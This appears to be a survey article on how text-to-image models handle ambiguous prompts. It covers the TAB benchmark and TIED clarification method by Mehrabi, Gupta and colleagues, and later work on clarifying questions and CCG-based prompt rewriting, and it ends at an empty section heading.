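# Rahul Gupta and Co-authors on Resolving Ambiguous Prompts in Text-to-Image Models

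## What makes an image prompt ambiguous, and how the benchmark captures it

A text-to-image model, such as OpenAI's DALL-E or Stability AI's Stable Diffusion, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. People write prompts in ordinary language, which often permits more than one reading. A prompt is ambiguous when its reasonable readings would give different pictures. For example, "The girl enters the room with flowers" could describe a girl carrying flowers or a room that has flowers in it.

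In November 2022 ten researchers posted *Is the Elephant Flying?*, a preprint on how image generators handle ambiguous prompts (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2022). It contributes a set of 1,200 ambiguous prompts for testing, and a method in which a language model asks the user what they meant before the generator makes an image. Ninareh Mehrabi is the lead author and Rahul Gupta the last author. The other eight, in alphabetical order, are Kai-Wei Chang, Jwala Dhamala, Aram Galstyan, Palash Goyal, Qian Hu, Varun Kumar, Apurv Verma and Richard Zemel. Mehrabi was then at the University of Southern California and did the work as an intern at Amazon Alexa, where the other nine were based. The peer-reviewed version, *Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, appeared at the 2023 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023).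 The paper doesn't say who did what, so its claims belong to all ten jointly, not to Gupta alone.

### Why a picture forces a choice

An image generator first passes the prompt through a text encoder, a neural network that turns words into lists of numbers. In a diffusion model, the most common design, the system then starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, using the encoder's numbers to guide each step toward a picture that fits the words. The basic procedure includes no step for asking the user what they meant. But a picture has to settle details that a sentence can leave open, such as where the flowers are. The image therefore shows some reading of the prompt even if nobody chose it, and the reading can differ between runs because the starting noise does. Mehrabi and colleagues saw this with DALL-E, which gave them a varied set of images for a single ambiguous prompt.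 They also had a practical reason to study ambiguity in image generation rather than in, say, translation, since anyone who looks at a picture can usually tell which reading it shows.

### Six types of ambiguity

The prompts make up the Text-to-image Ambiguity Benchmark (TAB), which covers six main types of ambiguity. Three concern syntax, or how the words of a sentence group together. In the prepositional-phrase type, a phrase such as "with a green plate" can attach to more than one part of the sentence, as can a phrase such as "holding a birthday cake" in the verb-phrase type. In the conjunction type, it is unclear which of the items joined by "and" or "or" a word applies to.

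Two more types concern discourse, the links between one clause or sentence and the next. In anaphora, a pronoun refers back to something mentioned earlier, which is ambiguous when it could refer to more than one thing. Ellipsis omits words that the reader must fill in. The sixth type, which the authors call fairness, covers people whose identity the prompt doesn't state.

| Type | Prompts | Example | Readings |
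|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 74 | The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate. | The girl has the plate, or the plate is on the shelf. |
| Verb phrase | 243 | The girl hits the boy holding a birthday cake. | The girl holds the cake, or the boy does. |
| Conjunction | 127 | The girl looks at the red butterfly and bird. | The bird is red, or it is not. |
| Anaphora | 21 | The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is red. | The bird is red, or the butterfly is. |
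| Ellipsis | 45 | The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat. | The wolf eats both animals, or the wolf and the cat eat the rabbit. |
| Fairness | 355 | An image of a doctor. | The doctor is male or female, young or old, dark-skinned or light-skinned. |
| Complex, combined and miscellaneous | 335 | The police threatened the doctor with a gun. | Either party has the gun, and the identity of both is open. |

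The last row holds three more kinds of prompts. The complex prompts are simpler ones that the authors lengthened by hand without changing the ambiguity. In one, a girl waves at "the old man and woman," and the longer version adds that she waves gracefully, to show respect and gratitude. The combined prompts, like the one about the police, contain both a fairness ambiguity and a linguistic one in the same sentence. The miscellaneous prompts fit no other category. One example is "porcelain egg container," where either the egg or the container could be porcelain.

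The counts are very uneven, which affects any average over the whole benchmark. Fairness prompts are the largest group, at 30% of the total. Nearly half of the 510 prompts in the five linguistic types are verb-phrase cases, while any conclusion about anaphora is based on 21 sentences.

Fairness prompts differ from the benchmark's other prompts because they are underspecified. "The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat." has two meanings, whereas "An image of a doctor" has one meaning but leaves out details. Underspecification has no natural limit, since the prompt omits the doctor's height, the room and the time of day as well as the doctor's gender. Mehrabi and colleagues therefore had to decide which omissions to count as ambiguity. They limited themselves to gender, age and skin color, with two values for each. They acknowledged that these are only a few of the characteristics that make up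 an identity, and that covering every open dimension at once would lead to a combinatorial explosion. They made the choice on social grounds, because a generator may follow stereotypes when the prompt doesn't specify a doctor's gender.

Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino (2026) revised these categories in *LaViSA*, which started from TAB's sentences to build a test of the reverse skill, in which a model must say which reading of a sentence an image shows. They dropped the fairness type because they regarded it as a matter of visual representation rather than meaning. They also split the conjunction type into three, according to whether the scope of an adjective, a verb or the conjunction itself is ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model they tested, matched every image to the right reading for 82% of the adjective sentences, 73% of the verb sentences and 60% of the conjunction sentences. Part of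 the last drop is an artifact, because the conjunction sentences had three candidate readings and the others had two. Still, a single "conjunction" score in TAB probably averages over problems of different difficulty.

TAB covers ambiguity that comes from structure or omission, but it has no type for words with more than one meaning and does not cover them systematically. The paper's introduction gives the example "a picture of cricket," which could mean the insect or the game, and leaves such cases to future work.

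### One entry in full

The prompt that gave the preprint its title, "An elephant and a bird flying," shows how TAB stores an ambiguity. The doubt is whether "flying" describes both animals or only the bird. Along with the prompt, the entry has three lists:

- The visual setups, which are sentences that each state one possible reading: "the elephant is flying" and "the elephant is not flying."
- A label for each setup, here "uncommonsensical" for the flying elephant and "commonsensical" for the other.
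- Each setup in question form: "is the elephant flying?" and "is the elephant not flying?"

The setups and questions serve as the answer key for the language model's clarifications. The questions can also be used to check the finished images. If the user wanted the elephant in the air, an experimenter can give the image and the question "is the elephant flying?" to a visual question answering model, which answers questions about pictures, and count a "yes" as a success. The negative form works less well, because a "yes" to "is the elephant not flying?" is unclear in English. The questions were still in use in October 2026, when *CCG Diffusion*, a study of a grammar-based way to make generators follow one reading, took all 74 prepositional-phrase prompts from TAB, generated images from five random starting points for each reading, and judged them with TAB's yes/no questions.

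The authors did not use the common-sense labels in their own experiments but included them as a resource for other researchers.

### From LAVA to TAB

TAB reworks the Language and Vision Ambiguities corpus (LAVA), first presented in 2015. Berzak, Barbu and colleagues (2016), in *Do You See What I Mean?*, describe LAVA as 237 ambiguous sentences with 1,679 short videos that act out the different readings. Their task was to choose the reading of a sentence that matched a given video. The researchers made the sentences by filling templates from a very small vocabulary of three objects (a chair, a bag and a telescope), two colors, seven verbs and a few proper names. A typical sentence is "Claire left the green chair with a yellow bag." The term "visual setup" also comes from this corpus.

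Image generation goes from an interpretation to a picture, the reverse of LAVA's task, so LAVA's videos were of no use. Mehrabi and colleagues kept the 112 LAVA sentences that would work as still images and wrote 1,088 new ones. They widened the range of objects and scenes, and replaced names like Claire and Bill with "the girl" and "the boy," because nobody can tell from a picture which person is Claire. For the fairness prompts, they took lists of activities and occupations from earlier bias research and inserted each item into a fixed phrase such as "A person eating" or "An image of a doctor."

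LAVA has 498 visual setups, about two per prompt, while TAB has 4,690, almost four per prompt. The fairness prompts probably explain the higher ratio. The worked example of a fairness prompt, about a violinist, has six setups, and if all 355 fairness prompts have six, they account for 2,130 of TAB's total.

LAVA, by Berzak and colleagues, has a class of 35 sentences such as "Claire and Bill moved a chair," which could mean one chair or two. TAB does not include this as a main type, although a still picture could easily show the difference. TAB also has fewer anaphora sentences than LAVA, 21 instead of 36.

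One expert annotator wrote the setups and the other elements of each entry, and two others checked that they made sense. The dataset description gives no figure for how often the checkers disagreed. When Lee and colleagues fed TAB's sentences to DALL-E 3 for their own benchmark, it rejected some for their content, including "The girl killed the boy with a gun" and a sentence about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Lee and colleagues replaced the violent verbs with neutral ones like "greet" and the politicians with descriptions of unnamed men. Rerunning the original prompts on a generator with similar filters will likely produce some refusals unrelated to ambiguity.

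TAB's prompts may also differ from what people really type. "The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat." reads like a grammar exercise because most of the linguistic prompts came from templates. In *Visualizing Ambiguity*, Elsharif, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2025) looked through collections of real Stable Diffusion prompts and noticed that prepositional phrases were frequent and often made the prompt ambiguous, though they gave no count. If they are right, the most common type of ambiguity in real prompts may be one that makes up only 6% of TAB.

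### What generators do when nobody clarifies

Elsharif and colleagues also directly tested how image generators handle ambiguity unaided. They had ChatGPT write 30 ambiguous prompts: ten syntactic, ten lexical (a word with two senses, as in "Glasses on the table") and ten figurative ("He is feeling blue"). Ten people voted on the better reading of each syntactic and lexical prompt. For the figurative prompts, the researchers assumed that people would choose the figurative reading. In July 2024 they generated ten images per prompt with each of DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, 600 in all. The researchers themselves judged which reading each image showed.

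| Ambiguity | Generator | Human reading only | Other reading only | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | DALL-E 3 | 32% | 23% | 45% |
| Syntactic | Stable Diffusion XL | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| Lexical | DALL-E 3 | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| Lexical | Stable Diffusion XL | 41% | 38% | 21% |
| Figurative | DALL-E 3 | 34% | 0% | 56% |
| Figurative | Stable Diffusion XL | 63% | 0% | 27% |

These numbers need some caution because the figurative rows add up to only 90% and the text of *Visualizing Ambiguity* contradicts its tables in places. For example, DALL-E 3 matches the human reading in 40 of the 100 syntactic images according to the text, but in 32 according to the table. Small differences between the two generators also mean little, since there were only ten prompts per type and the researchers judged the images themselves.

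Nearly half of the images generated from syntactically ambiguous prompts mixed the two readings, a figure that is the same in the paper's text and table. For example, "A man walking next to a girl holding an umbrella" asks for one umbrella, held by one person, so a picture that gives umbrellas to both is wrong under either reading. The interpretation also varied between runs. Across ten runs, 40% of the syntactic prompts in DALL-E 3 and 50% in Stable Diffusion XL produced more than one interpretation.

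### The case for asking instead of guessing

In the preprint, Mehrabi and colleagues gave two reasons not to have software resolve the ambiguity without asking the user, by picking the reading that fits the everyday world, where birds fly and elephants do not. The published version omits this passage. The first reason is that sometimes every reading is sensible. A red bird is as ordinary as a red butterfly, so only the user can say which was meant. The second is that the user sometimes wants the unusual reading. Someone illustrating a children's book may want a flying elephant, and a system that always chose the plausible scene would get that request wrong. This second reason seems especially strong for image generators, since people often use them for things they could never photograph.

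The votes that Elsharif and colleagues collected give a rough measure of how much people disagree about ambiguous prompts. Across the ten syntactic prompts, the more popular reading got 76% of the votes on average, so a system that always chose it would have disagreed with a voter almost one time in four. Only one of those prompts got a unanimous vote. The favorites were also hard to predict. Seven of the ten voters took "The chicken is ready to eat" to be about a live chicken waiting for its meal. Ten voters is a tiny sample, though, and they were judging somebody else's sentence rather than saying what they would have meant by it.

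The same 76% can also be used to argue against always asking. If a guess is right three times out of four, a question before every image would annoy most users, and it might be better to guess when one reading clearly dominates and ask otherwise. TAB's common-sense labels would be a good starting point for testing this policy, because they separate prompts with one sensible reading from prompts with several. Mehrabi and colleagues did not test it. They left detecting ambiguity to later work and gave the language model only prompts they already knew were ambiguous.

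## How a language model asks the user what was meant

Mehrabi and colleagues proposed a method for asking the user, called Text-to-ImagE Disambiguation (TIED), which puts a language model between the user and the image generator. The language model drafts a clarification, the user responds, and the generator receives a longer prompt. Neither model needs further training, so TIED can work with any generator that takes text.

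### One prompt, step by step

Suppose someone types "The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is green" and has a green bird in mind. TIED uses few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the language model's input. The input opens with the instruction "Generate disambiguating question." Six examples follow, one for each main type of ambiguity in TAB but none taken from it, and each pairs an ambiguous sentence with a question about it. The example closest to this prompt pairs "The cat likes the bird and the fish; it is yellow" with "Is the fish yellow?" The user's prompt goes last, and the model continues the pattern with "Is the bird green?"

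The user confirms that the bird is green. TIED adds "The bird is green." to the end of the original prompt and passes the whole text to the generator. This version is called QA-TIED, for question answering. In the other version, VS-TIED, the examples show lists of visual setups instead of questions. The model then offers "The bird is green" and "The butterfly is green," and the user picks the first, which gives the same final prompt.

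QA-TIED needs only one good question, and the user can answer in their own words. But a yes-or-no question resolves only one ambiguity. If the prompt is "The police threatened the doctor with a gun," a question about the gun doesn't settle either person's identity. VS-TIED lists the possible readings, which may show the user one they had not noticed. The list must be complete, though, because the user can't pick a reading that the model left out.

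In both versions, the ambiguous sentence stays in the prompt. *CCG Diffusion* criticizes TIED for this because the generator's text encoder still has to relate the added sentence to the original one.

Sometimes the model writes a useless question or list, and the user leaves the question unanswered or picks nothing from the list. TIED has no step for trying again, so the prompt stays ambiguous.

### How good the questions were

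Mehrabi and colleagues tested three language models: GPT-2 (117 million parameters), GPT-neo (2.7 billion) and OPT (350 million). They compared each model's output with TAB's questions and setups, using two standard measures of word overlap that run from 0 to 1. BLEU counts runs of up to four words that the output shares with the reference text. The version of ROUGE they used counts single shared words.

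| Model | One question (BLEU / ROUGE) | Several questions | Visual setups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.39 / 0.58 | 0.31 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.52 |
| GPT-neo | 0.46 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.20 / 0.44 |
| OPT | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.41 / 0.58 | 0.31 / 0.60 |

The scores fell when the sentences got longer. GPT-neo's BLEU for a single question was 0.48 on simple prompts that also had a complex version, and 0.34 on the complex versions. GPT-2 dropped from 0.43 to 0.31 and OPT from 0.45 to 0.28.

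The failures were often odd. Given "An image of a biologist," a model generated "is the animal a mammal?" For a dancer, it generated a question about whether the dancer was dancing. Changing one word in a prompt could also make the question worse. "The ladybug sits next to the girl eating vegetable" led to "is the ladybug eating vegetable?", and the answer to that would resolve the ambiguity. With a giraffe in place of the ladybug, the model just turned the sentence into a question: "is the giraffe sitting next to the girl eating vegetable?"

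That last example also shows a weakness in the scoring. If the reference is "is the giraffe eating vegetable?", the useless question contains all five of those words plus five others. Its ROUGE score would be about 0.67, higher than any model's average in the table.

Mehrabi and colleagues knew that text overlap might not measure usefulness, so they added a human test. A person playing the user received one of TAB's readings at a time, treated it as their own intention, and responded only if the model's output helped to express it. The success rate was the share of outputs that got a response. Across the six ambiguity types, the success rate for questions had a correlation of 0.863 with ROUGE and 0.546 with BLEU. For setups, the correlations were 0.829 with ROUGE and 0.424 with BLEU.

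Six data points are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.98 for ROUGE's 0.863, and the interval for BLEU's 0.546 includes zero. Even a perfect correlation would show only that ROUGE ranks the types of ambiguity correctly, not that ROUGE scores distinguish good questions from bad ones, and the giraffe example suggests that they don't.

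### Do questions work better than setups?

Mehrabi and colleagues concluded that these models find it harder to write setups than questions. They suggested that this is because there are fewer ways to word a clarifying question than to describe a scene. All three models had higher BLEU scores for questions, but OPT's ROUGE score was slightly higher for setups.

The middle column of the table suggests that GPT-neo has difficulty with the form of the output, not the number of readings it has to generate. Its BLEU score drops by only 0.03 from one question to several, but by 0.23 from several questions to several setups, which carry the same information in a different form. Part of the larger drop may be an artifact, because a correct setup in unexpected words gets a low score.

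The human test can't settle the comparison between questions and setups, because it covered only GPT-neo. The researchers chose that model for its scores on questions, but it was the weakest of the three at writing setups. Even so, the person playing the user clarified 805 readings through GPT-neo's setups and 812 through its questions. Those are totals, not success rates, and the charts of success by type show higher rates for questions. Still, the practical gap looks smaller than the BLEU scores imply, and a human test of OPT might have shown no gap.

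In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-2 between one and six examples of a single ambiguity type. With six ellipsis examples, its BLEU score on ellipsis reached 0.93, but its score on prepositional phrases stayed at zero however many ellipsis examples it received. More examples did not always help even within a type. The fairness score was 0.74 with one fairness example, 0.39 with four and 0.92 with six. GPT-2 seems to have copied a sentence pattern more than it learned to find ambiguity.

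All three models are now outdated. Mehrabi and colleagues defended them in the preprint by citing evidence that small models can learn well from a few examples, but even the largest has only about a third as many parameters as the small model used in a 2026 study discussed below. A current model would be unlikely to ask whether a biologist is a mammal. The scores reflect what models could do in 2022 and should not count against the idea of asking the user.

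### Noticing an ambiguity and acting on it

TIED also depends on someone else to detect the ambiguity it resolves, and better models do not remove this limit. All six worked examples contain an ambiguous prompt, so a model that follows the pattern will probably ask a question about every prompt it gets, even clear ones.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested whether language models recognize ambiguity and ask about it, using text questions rather than image prompts. When asked directly whether a query was ambiguous, the models could often recognize that it was. When asked to answer the query, the same models rarely asked for clarification and tended to settle on one reading without mentioning it. Adding retrieved documents to the input made them even less likely to ask. *CCG Diffusion*, however, cites research in which language models do not reliably recognize ambiguity. The two views are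 partly compatible, since a model's apparent awareness of ambiguity depends on whether its task is to analyze the query or to answer it. This suggests that an image system should check for ambiguity in a separate step before generating an image.

In *T2I-Copilot* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a language model lists the unclear elements of the prompt before the system generates an image. It gives a reason for each and writes a question. "Mustang," for instance, could be a horse or a car. Then either the user answers or the model fills in the gaps itself. Adding this step raised the system's score on an automatic measure of how well images match their prompts from 0.755 to 0.813. But no user answered questions in that test, so the result supports analyzing the prompt carefully, not asking the user about it. The researchers tested human input only at a later stage, when people commented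 on finished images, and this added about 3%.

### Choosing among many possible questions

A prompt with two readings needs one question, but an underspecified prompt could lead to hundreds, so the system has to choose which to ask. Hahn, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind did early work on this problem in *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024). They described TIED as resolving double meanings, whereas they wanted to fill in missing details. This contrast is a little too simple, since the fairness prompts in TAB are also missing details.

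Their system keeps a "belief graph," a chart of what the user probably wants. It lists the things that may appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them, each with probabilities and an importance score. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 9% chance that the cuisine is American and a 35% chance that a fork is present. The user can answer questions or correct the graph directly.

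Hahn and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the next question:

- A fixed formula multiplied each item's importance by its uncertainty and asked about the item with the highest result, usually as a multiple-choice question.
- A language model saw the graph and the conversation so far, and wrote a question.
- A language model saw only the conversation and four principles: don't repeat, reduce uncertainty, stay relevant, and be easy to answer.

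A simulated user with a detailed description of a target picture answered 15 questions from each agent. The researchers then scored how well the final image fit that description, from 0 to 1.

| Image set | No questions | Formula | Graph and conversation | Principles and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Captions | 0.298 | 0.583 | 0.663 | 0.775 |
| ImageInWords | 0.371 | 0.506 | 0.570 | 0.662 |
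| DesignBench | 0.353 | 0.685 | 0.855 | 0.955 |

According to the abstract, asking questions makes scores at least twice as high, but on ImageInWords even the best agent reached only 1.8 times the baseline without questions. Human raters preferred an agent's image to the one made without questions in roughly 80% of cases or more. In a survey of 143 regular users of image generators, 91% thought clarifying questions could or would likely help their work.

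The agent that did not use the graph to form its questions did best. Hahn and colleagues found that the second agent lagged because it relied too heavily on importance scores that were sometimes wrong. The graph did not improve the questions, though it may still be useful for showing users what the system has assumed. The large gains over the baseline are less surprising than they look, because the baseline had only a short prompt, while the agents received 15 answers drawn from a full description. Almost any extra information would have helped. The comparison between the agents is more informative. The best one tended to ask broader questions, which were harder to answer but drew out more information per turn.

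### What a question is worth

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, started from a definition of a good question. It comes from decision theory, where it is known as the value of information:

*Value of a question = how satisfied the user can expect to be if the system asks, hears the answer and then makes the best image it can, minus how satisfied they can expect to be if it makes the best image it can now.*

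In the green bird example, suppose the right picture is worth 1 to the user, the wrong one is worth 0, and both readings are equally likely. Guessing gives an expected value of 0.5 and asking gives 1, so the question is worth 0.5. In the small survey by Elsharif and colleagues, the favorite reading got 76% of the votes on average. If one reading has a 76% chance of being right, the question is worth only 0.24. Asking "Is the dancer dancing?" is worth nothing, because no answer would change the picture. The formula leaves out the user's time, so a system also needs a limit on how much it asks.

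A system can't calculate this value exactly because it doesn't know what the user wants. Pranav M R and colleagues therefore trained a model to ask valuable questions through practice. They broke detailed descriptions of photographs into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 details from each description, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. For example, one request described a yellow caution sign on a pole but left out details including the horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it.

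The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, received only the request. It asked a simulated user one question for each hidden detail. The simulated user was a second language model that had the full description but was instructed to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote a final description, and its reward was the share of hidden details included. It made 32 attempts at each request, and training favored those with above-average rewards. Details that were easy to guess appeared in most attempts, so including them did little to raise an attempt's reward above the average.

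On 78 new requests, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. When they couldn't ask questions, they recovered 14.8% and 13.6% respectively, so the gain came from asking, not from better guessing. The untrained assistant's low score also shows that it was not good at choosing which question to ask, even though it could write fluent ones.

The trained assistant achieved some of its gain by asking for more at once. Its questions were longer, and 31% of the simulated user's answers to them revealed two or more hidden details, although the simulated user was supposed to reveal one at a time. When the number of questions is fixed, asking broad ones is the obvious strategy. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of effort, which makes a test with people more important.

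### The test with people

Pranav M R and colleagues ran a study with 76 participants and 456 sessions, and registered their plan in advance. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered questions until they chose to stop or reached 15. The system then generated a single image. Each participant did three sessions with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one.

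| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the dialogue | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in image similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final image with one made from the participant's first prompt, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The trained assistant produced almost twice the improvement, but both numbers are small. They may be small partly because participants began with prompts of about 74 words, which left much less to ask about than "An image of a doctor" does. Participants answered fewer questions and finished sooner, but they read and wrote more. The researchers did not measure whether the work felt easier or whether participants liked the images better.

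The study has other limits. Participants could see the photograph throughout, whereas real users often have only a vague idea, change their minds or are happy to leave some choices to the system. The study tested one assistant on one task and compared it only with an untrained version of the same assistant. A larger model with good instructions, like Hahn and colleagues' best agent, might have done as well without such training.

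The assistant also did not learn when to stop asking questions. In the study, the participants decided that. When Pranav M R and colleagues let the trained assistants decide in simulation, with up to twice as many questions as hidden details, the assistants stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number of questions. TIED skips this decision by assuming that every prompt needs a question. The value formula provides a way to make the decision in principle, but the training fixed the number of questions and rewarded asking better ones, not stopping at the right time.

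The experiment also does not show that such training would help with a sentence that has two meanings, because it only tested prompts that left details out. The trained assistant favored questions like "What should be included in the foreground", which remind people of things they forgot to mention. Someone who has written that "it is green" does not think they forgot anything, so a system probably still needs a narrow question like the one in TIED to find out whether they mean the bird or the butterfly.

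## Whether clarified prompts give the image the user intended

Clarifying a prompt only helps if the generated image reflects the clarification. Mehrabi and colleagues tested this by comparing the images that two generators produced from ambiguous prompts with those they produced after a user clarified the prompts.

### How they scored the images

The study used two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E and another group's DALL-E Mega. Each produced four images per prompt, and the study covered over 15,000 images. For each image, ViLT, a visual question answering model from 2021, answered TAB's question about the intended reading. An image counted as faithful if the answer was "yes," and the score was the share of faithful images.

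For DALL-E Mega, the researchers also tried a third version of each prompt. Adding a clarification to the end can make a prompt clumsy, so they had a separate language model paraphrase the combined text to sound more natural.

People then checked 400 of the images. For each image, three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform answered "yes," "no" or "unknown" to the same kind of question. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 (this statistic measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The correlation between the human results and ViLT's was 0.83 for DALL-E Mega and 0.75 for OpenAI's DALL-E, so Mehrabi and colleagues concluded that ViLT could be used in place of human evaluators.

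The correlations are weaker evidence for ViLT than they seem. A correlation only shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge that scored every type of prompt 20 points too high would still correlate perfectly with human scores. The human sample was also small, with 150 DALL-E Mega images for QA-TIED, 150 for VS-TIED, and 100 OpenAI images for QA-TIED. Dividing any of these evenly among the six ambiguity types and the two or three versions of the prompt leaves about eight images per combination, so a single image would change a score by about 12 percentage points.

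### What an unclarified prompt should score

If a prompt has two mutually exclusive readings and the test asks about both equally often, the unclarified prompt scores 50% with a perfect judge, even if the generator draws the same reading every time. Each image shows one reading, so the judge answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. This also holds for a fairness prompt whose six setups form three opposed pairs, such as young and old.

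In practice the baseline can be lower than 50% if some images show neither reading, or higher if some mix the two, because mixed images get a "yes" to both questions. If 45% of the images mixed the readings, as happened with DALL-E 3 on the syntactic prompts of Elsharif and colleagues, the unclarified prompts would score 72.5%.

TAB's questions test whether an image shows the intended reading, but not whether it also shows the other one. A stricter test would use both questions for every image and require a "yes" for the intended reading and a "no" for the other.

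### What the experiments found

Mehrabi and colleagues reported that clarification improved faithful generation by an average of "over 11%," but didn't state whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. If 50% of images matched the user's meaning before clarification, an increase of 11 percentage points would raise that to 61%, while a relative increase of 11% would raise it to about 55.5%. In both cases, more than a third of the images from clarified prompts would still not match what the user meant.

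The results for each ambiguity type appear only as bars in charts, but the text describes the main exceptions. Clarification made the images worse for prepositional-phrase prompts, which Mehrabi and colleagues attributed to image generators' trouble with prepositions. Ellipsis prompts remained hard to draw correctly, which they attributed to the sentences' complexity. Paraphrasing added a very slight improvement that was not significant.

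Surprisingly, clarifying prompts with prepositional phrases gave worse results, even though "The girl is holding the flowers" should be easier to draw than "The girl enters the room with flowers." Mehrabi and colleagues based this finding on the human ratings, and each bar in the chart may represent only about eight images, so the finding could be due to chance.

They ran two more checks with DALL-E Mega. In the first, they generated six images per prompt instead of four and got similar results. In the second, they replaced TAB's questions with ones GPT-neo had written and counted how often ViLT's answer matched the user's. The second check is useful because the right answer is sometimes "no," which gives less of an advantage to a model that tends to answer "yes."

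### The readings that never reached the generator

The researchers generated images only for the readings that the user had managed to clarify, 812 in QA-TIED and 805 in VS-TIED. For OpenAI's model, the company's restrictions reduced the QA-TIED count to 744.

The published paper does not give the number of readings the user attempted, but in the preprint Mehrabi and colleagues imply that it was all 4,690. If so, only about 17% of the readings led to a clarification, and a gain of 11 percentage points on those is about 2 points over all the readings.

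GPT-neo's poor questions are only part of the reason the share is so low. QA-TIED asks only one question, so even a perfect one about a doctor's gender would leave four of the six readings unclarified.

The clarified readings are probably also an uneven sample of TAB. The wording of GPT-neo's questions overlapped most with TAB's on verb-phrase prompts (ROUGE 0.84) and least on ellipsis prompts (0.47). The 11% figure therefore estimates how much a clarification helps once the system has one, for the kinds of prompts that a weak language model could ask about. A better model would obtain more clarifications, and image generators might handle the additional prompts better or worse.

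### A retest in 2026

Ryosuke Yamaki and four co-authors retested TAB's 74 prepositional-phrase prompts in *CCG Diffusion*. They added TAB's correct visual setup directly to each prompt, without using the language model or the user. This removes the selection problem, because every reading gets a clarification. The test also shows how well TIED could do on these prompts if the questions and answers were always right.

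They generated images with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Sana. Two current models, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, judged the images. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

| Method | Stable Diffusion (GPT-6 / Qwen3.8) | Sana (GPT-6 / Qwen3.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 63.0 / 55.3 | 64.1 / 60.7 |
| Original prompt with guidance | 66.9 / 62.2 | 66.4 / 60.1 |
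| Correct setup added, as in TIED | 70.0 / 60.0 | 70.9 / 67.7 |
| Correct setup added, with guidance | 67.2 / 63.5 | 73.5 / 68.2 |
| CCG Diffusion | 75.3 / 70.9 | 82.7 / 78.6 |

"Guidance" here means Predicated Diffusion, an earlier technique that tracks which regions each word influences as the image forms and adjusts those regions to fit the sentence's grammar.

Adding the correct setup raised the score by 4.7 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the generator and the judge. Yamaki and colleagues did not report whether this difference was significant, but the score rose in all four comparisons. This is evidence against the earlier finding that clarification harms prepositional-phrase prompts, at least for these generators.

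GPT-6 answered both questions about each image from an original prompt, so a score of 63.0% means 126 "yes" answers for every 100 images. At least 26 of every 100 images must therefore have received a "yes" to both. For Sana, the minimum is 28. Either many images showed both readings, perhaps with one bag on the chair and another in the girl's hand, or GPT-6 answered "yes" too often. For images from clarified prompts, GPT-6 answered only the question about the intended reading, so a second bag would not have lowered their scores either.

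### Why rewriting the prompt worked better

Yamaki and colleagues argue that TIED is limited because it keeps the ambiguous sentence in the prompt, so the image depends on how well the text encoder handles that sentence. Stable Diffusion's encoder, CLIP, represents word order and the relations between words poorly.

Their own method starts from the reading the user wants and replaces the sentence. It relies on Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG), in which each word has a category that specifies what it can combine with. In "The boy looks at the girl with a telescope," the category of "with" determines whether the telescope goes with the girl or with the boy's looking, so fixing that one category fixes the structure of the whole sentence. The system then writes a version that has only one reading:

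- If the girl has the telescope: "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at."
- If the boy has it: "With a telescope, the boy looks at the girl."

The system also steers the telescope and the person who should have it toward one half of the image, and the other person toward the other half.

On Sana, nearly all of the improvement came from the rewriting. Removing it lowered the score by 18.0 percentage points, while removing the layout guidance lowered it by only 0.9. On Stable Diffusion, the drops were 4.1 and 2.0 points, and neither was significant on its own. The models likely differ because Sana uses a language model, Gemma 2, as its text encoder. The two rewritten sentences contain almost the same words in a different order, so an encoder that handles word order poorly barely distinguishes them.

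This may also explain why paraphrasing helped so little in 2023. Mehrabi and colleagues' paraphraser restated the ambiguous sentence and the clarification together, and nothing required it to remove the ambiguity. Its purpose was to make the text more natural, whereas Yamaki and colleagues' sentences are rather unnatural but have a single meaning. The Stable Diffusion result suggests that an unambiguous sentence is not enough if the encoder can't use it. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two studies used different generators and the 2023 test covered all six types of ambiguity.

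The diagnosis still needs a cleaner test, such as adding the unambiguous sentence to the original prompt instead of replacing the prompt with it. If the score on Sana then fell back to around 71%, the leftover ambiguous sentence would be the cause. If it stayed near 83%, the cause would more likely be the wording of TIED's clarifications.

CCG Diffusion still needs someone to supply the intended reading. It could serve as the last step of TIED, after the user has clarified the prompt. So far it handles only prepositional phrases, and it takes 2.2 to 2.4 times as long as ordinary generation. Most of the extra time goes to the guidance, which made little difference on Sana, so rewriting the prompt alone might be a faster alternative. A current language model could probably write the unambiguous sentences without a special parser, but Yamaki and colleagues did not compare their method with that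 simpler approach.

### What a stronger image generator would change

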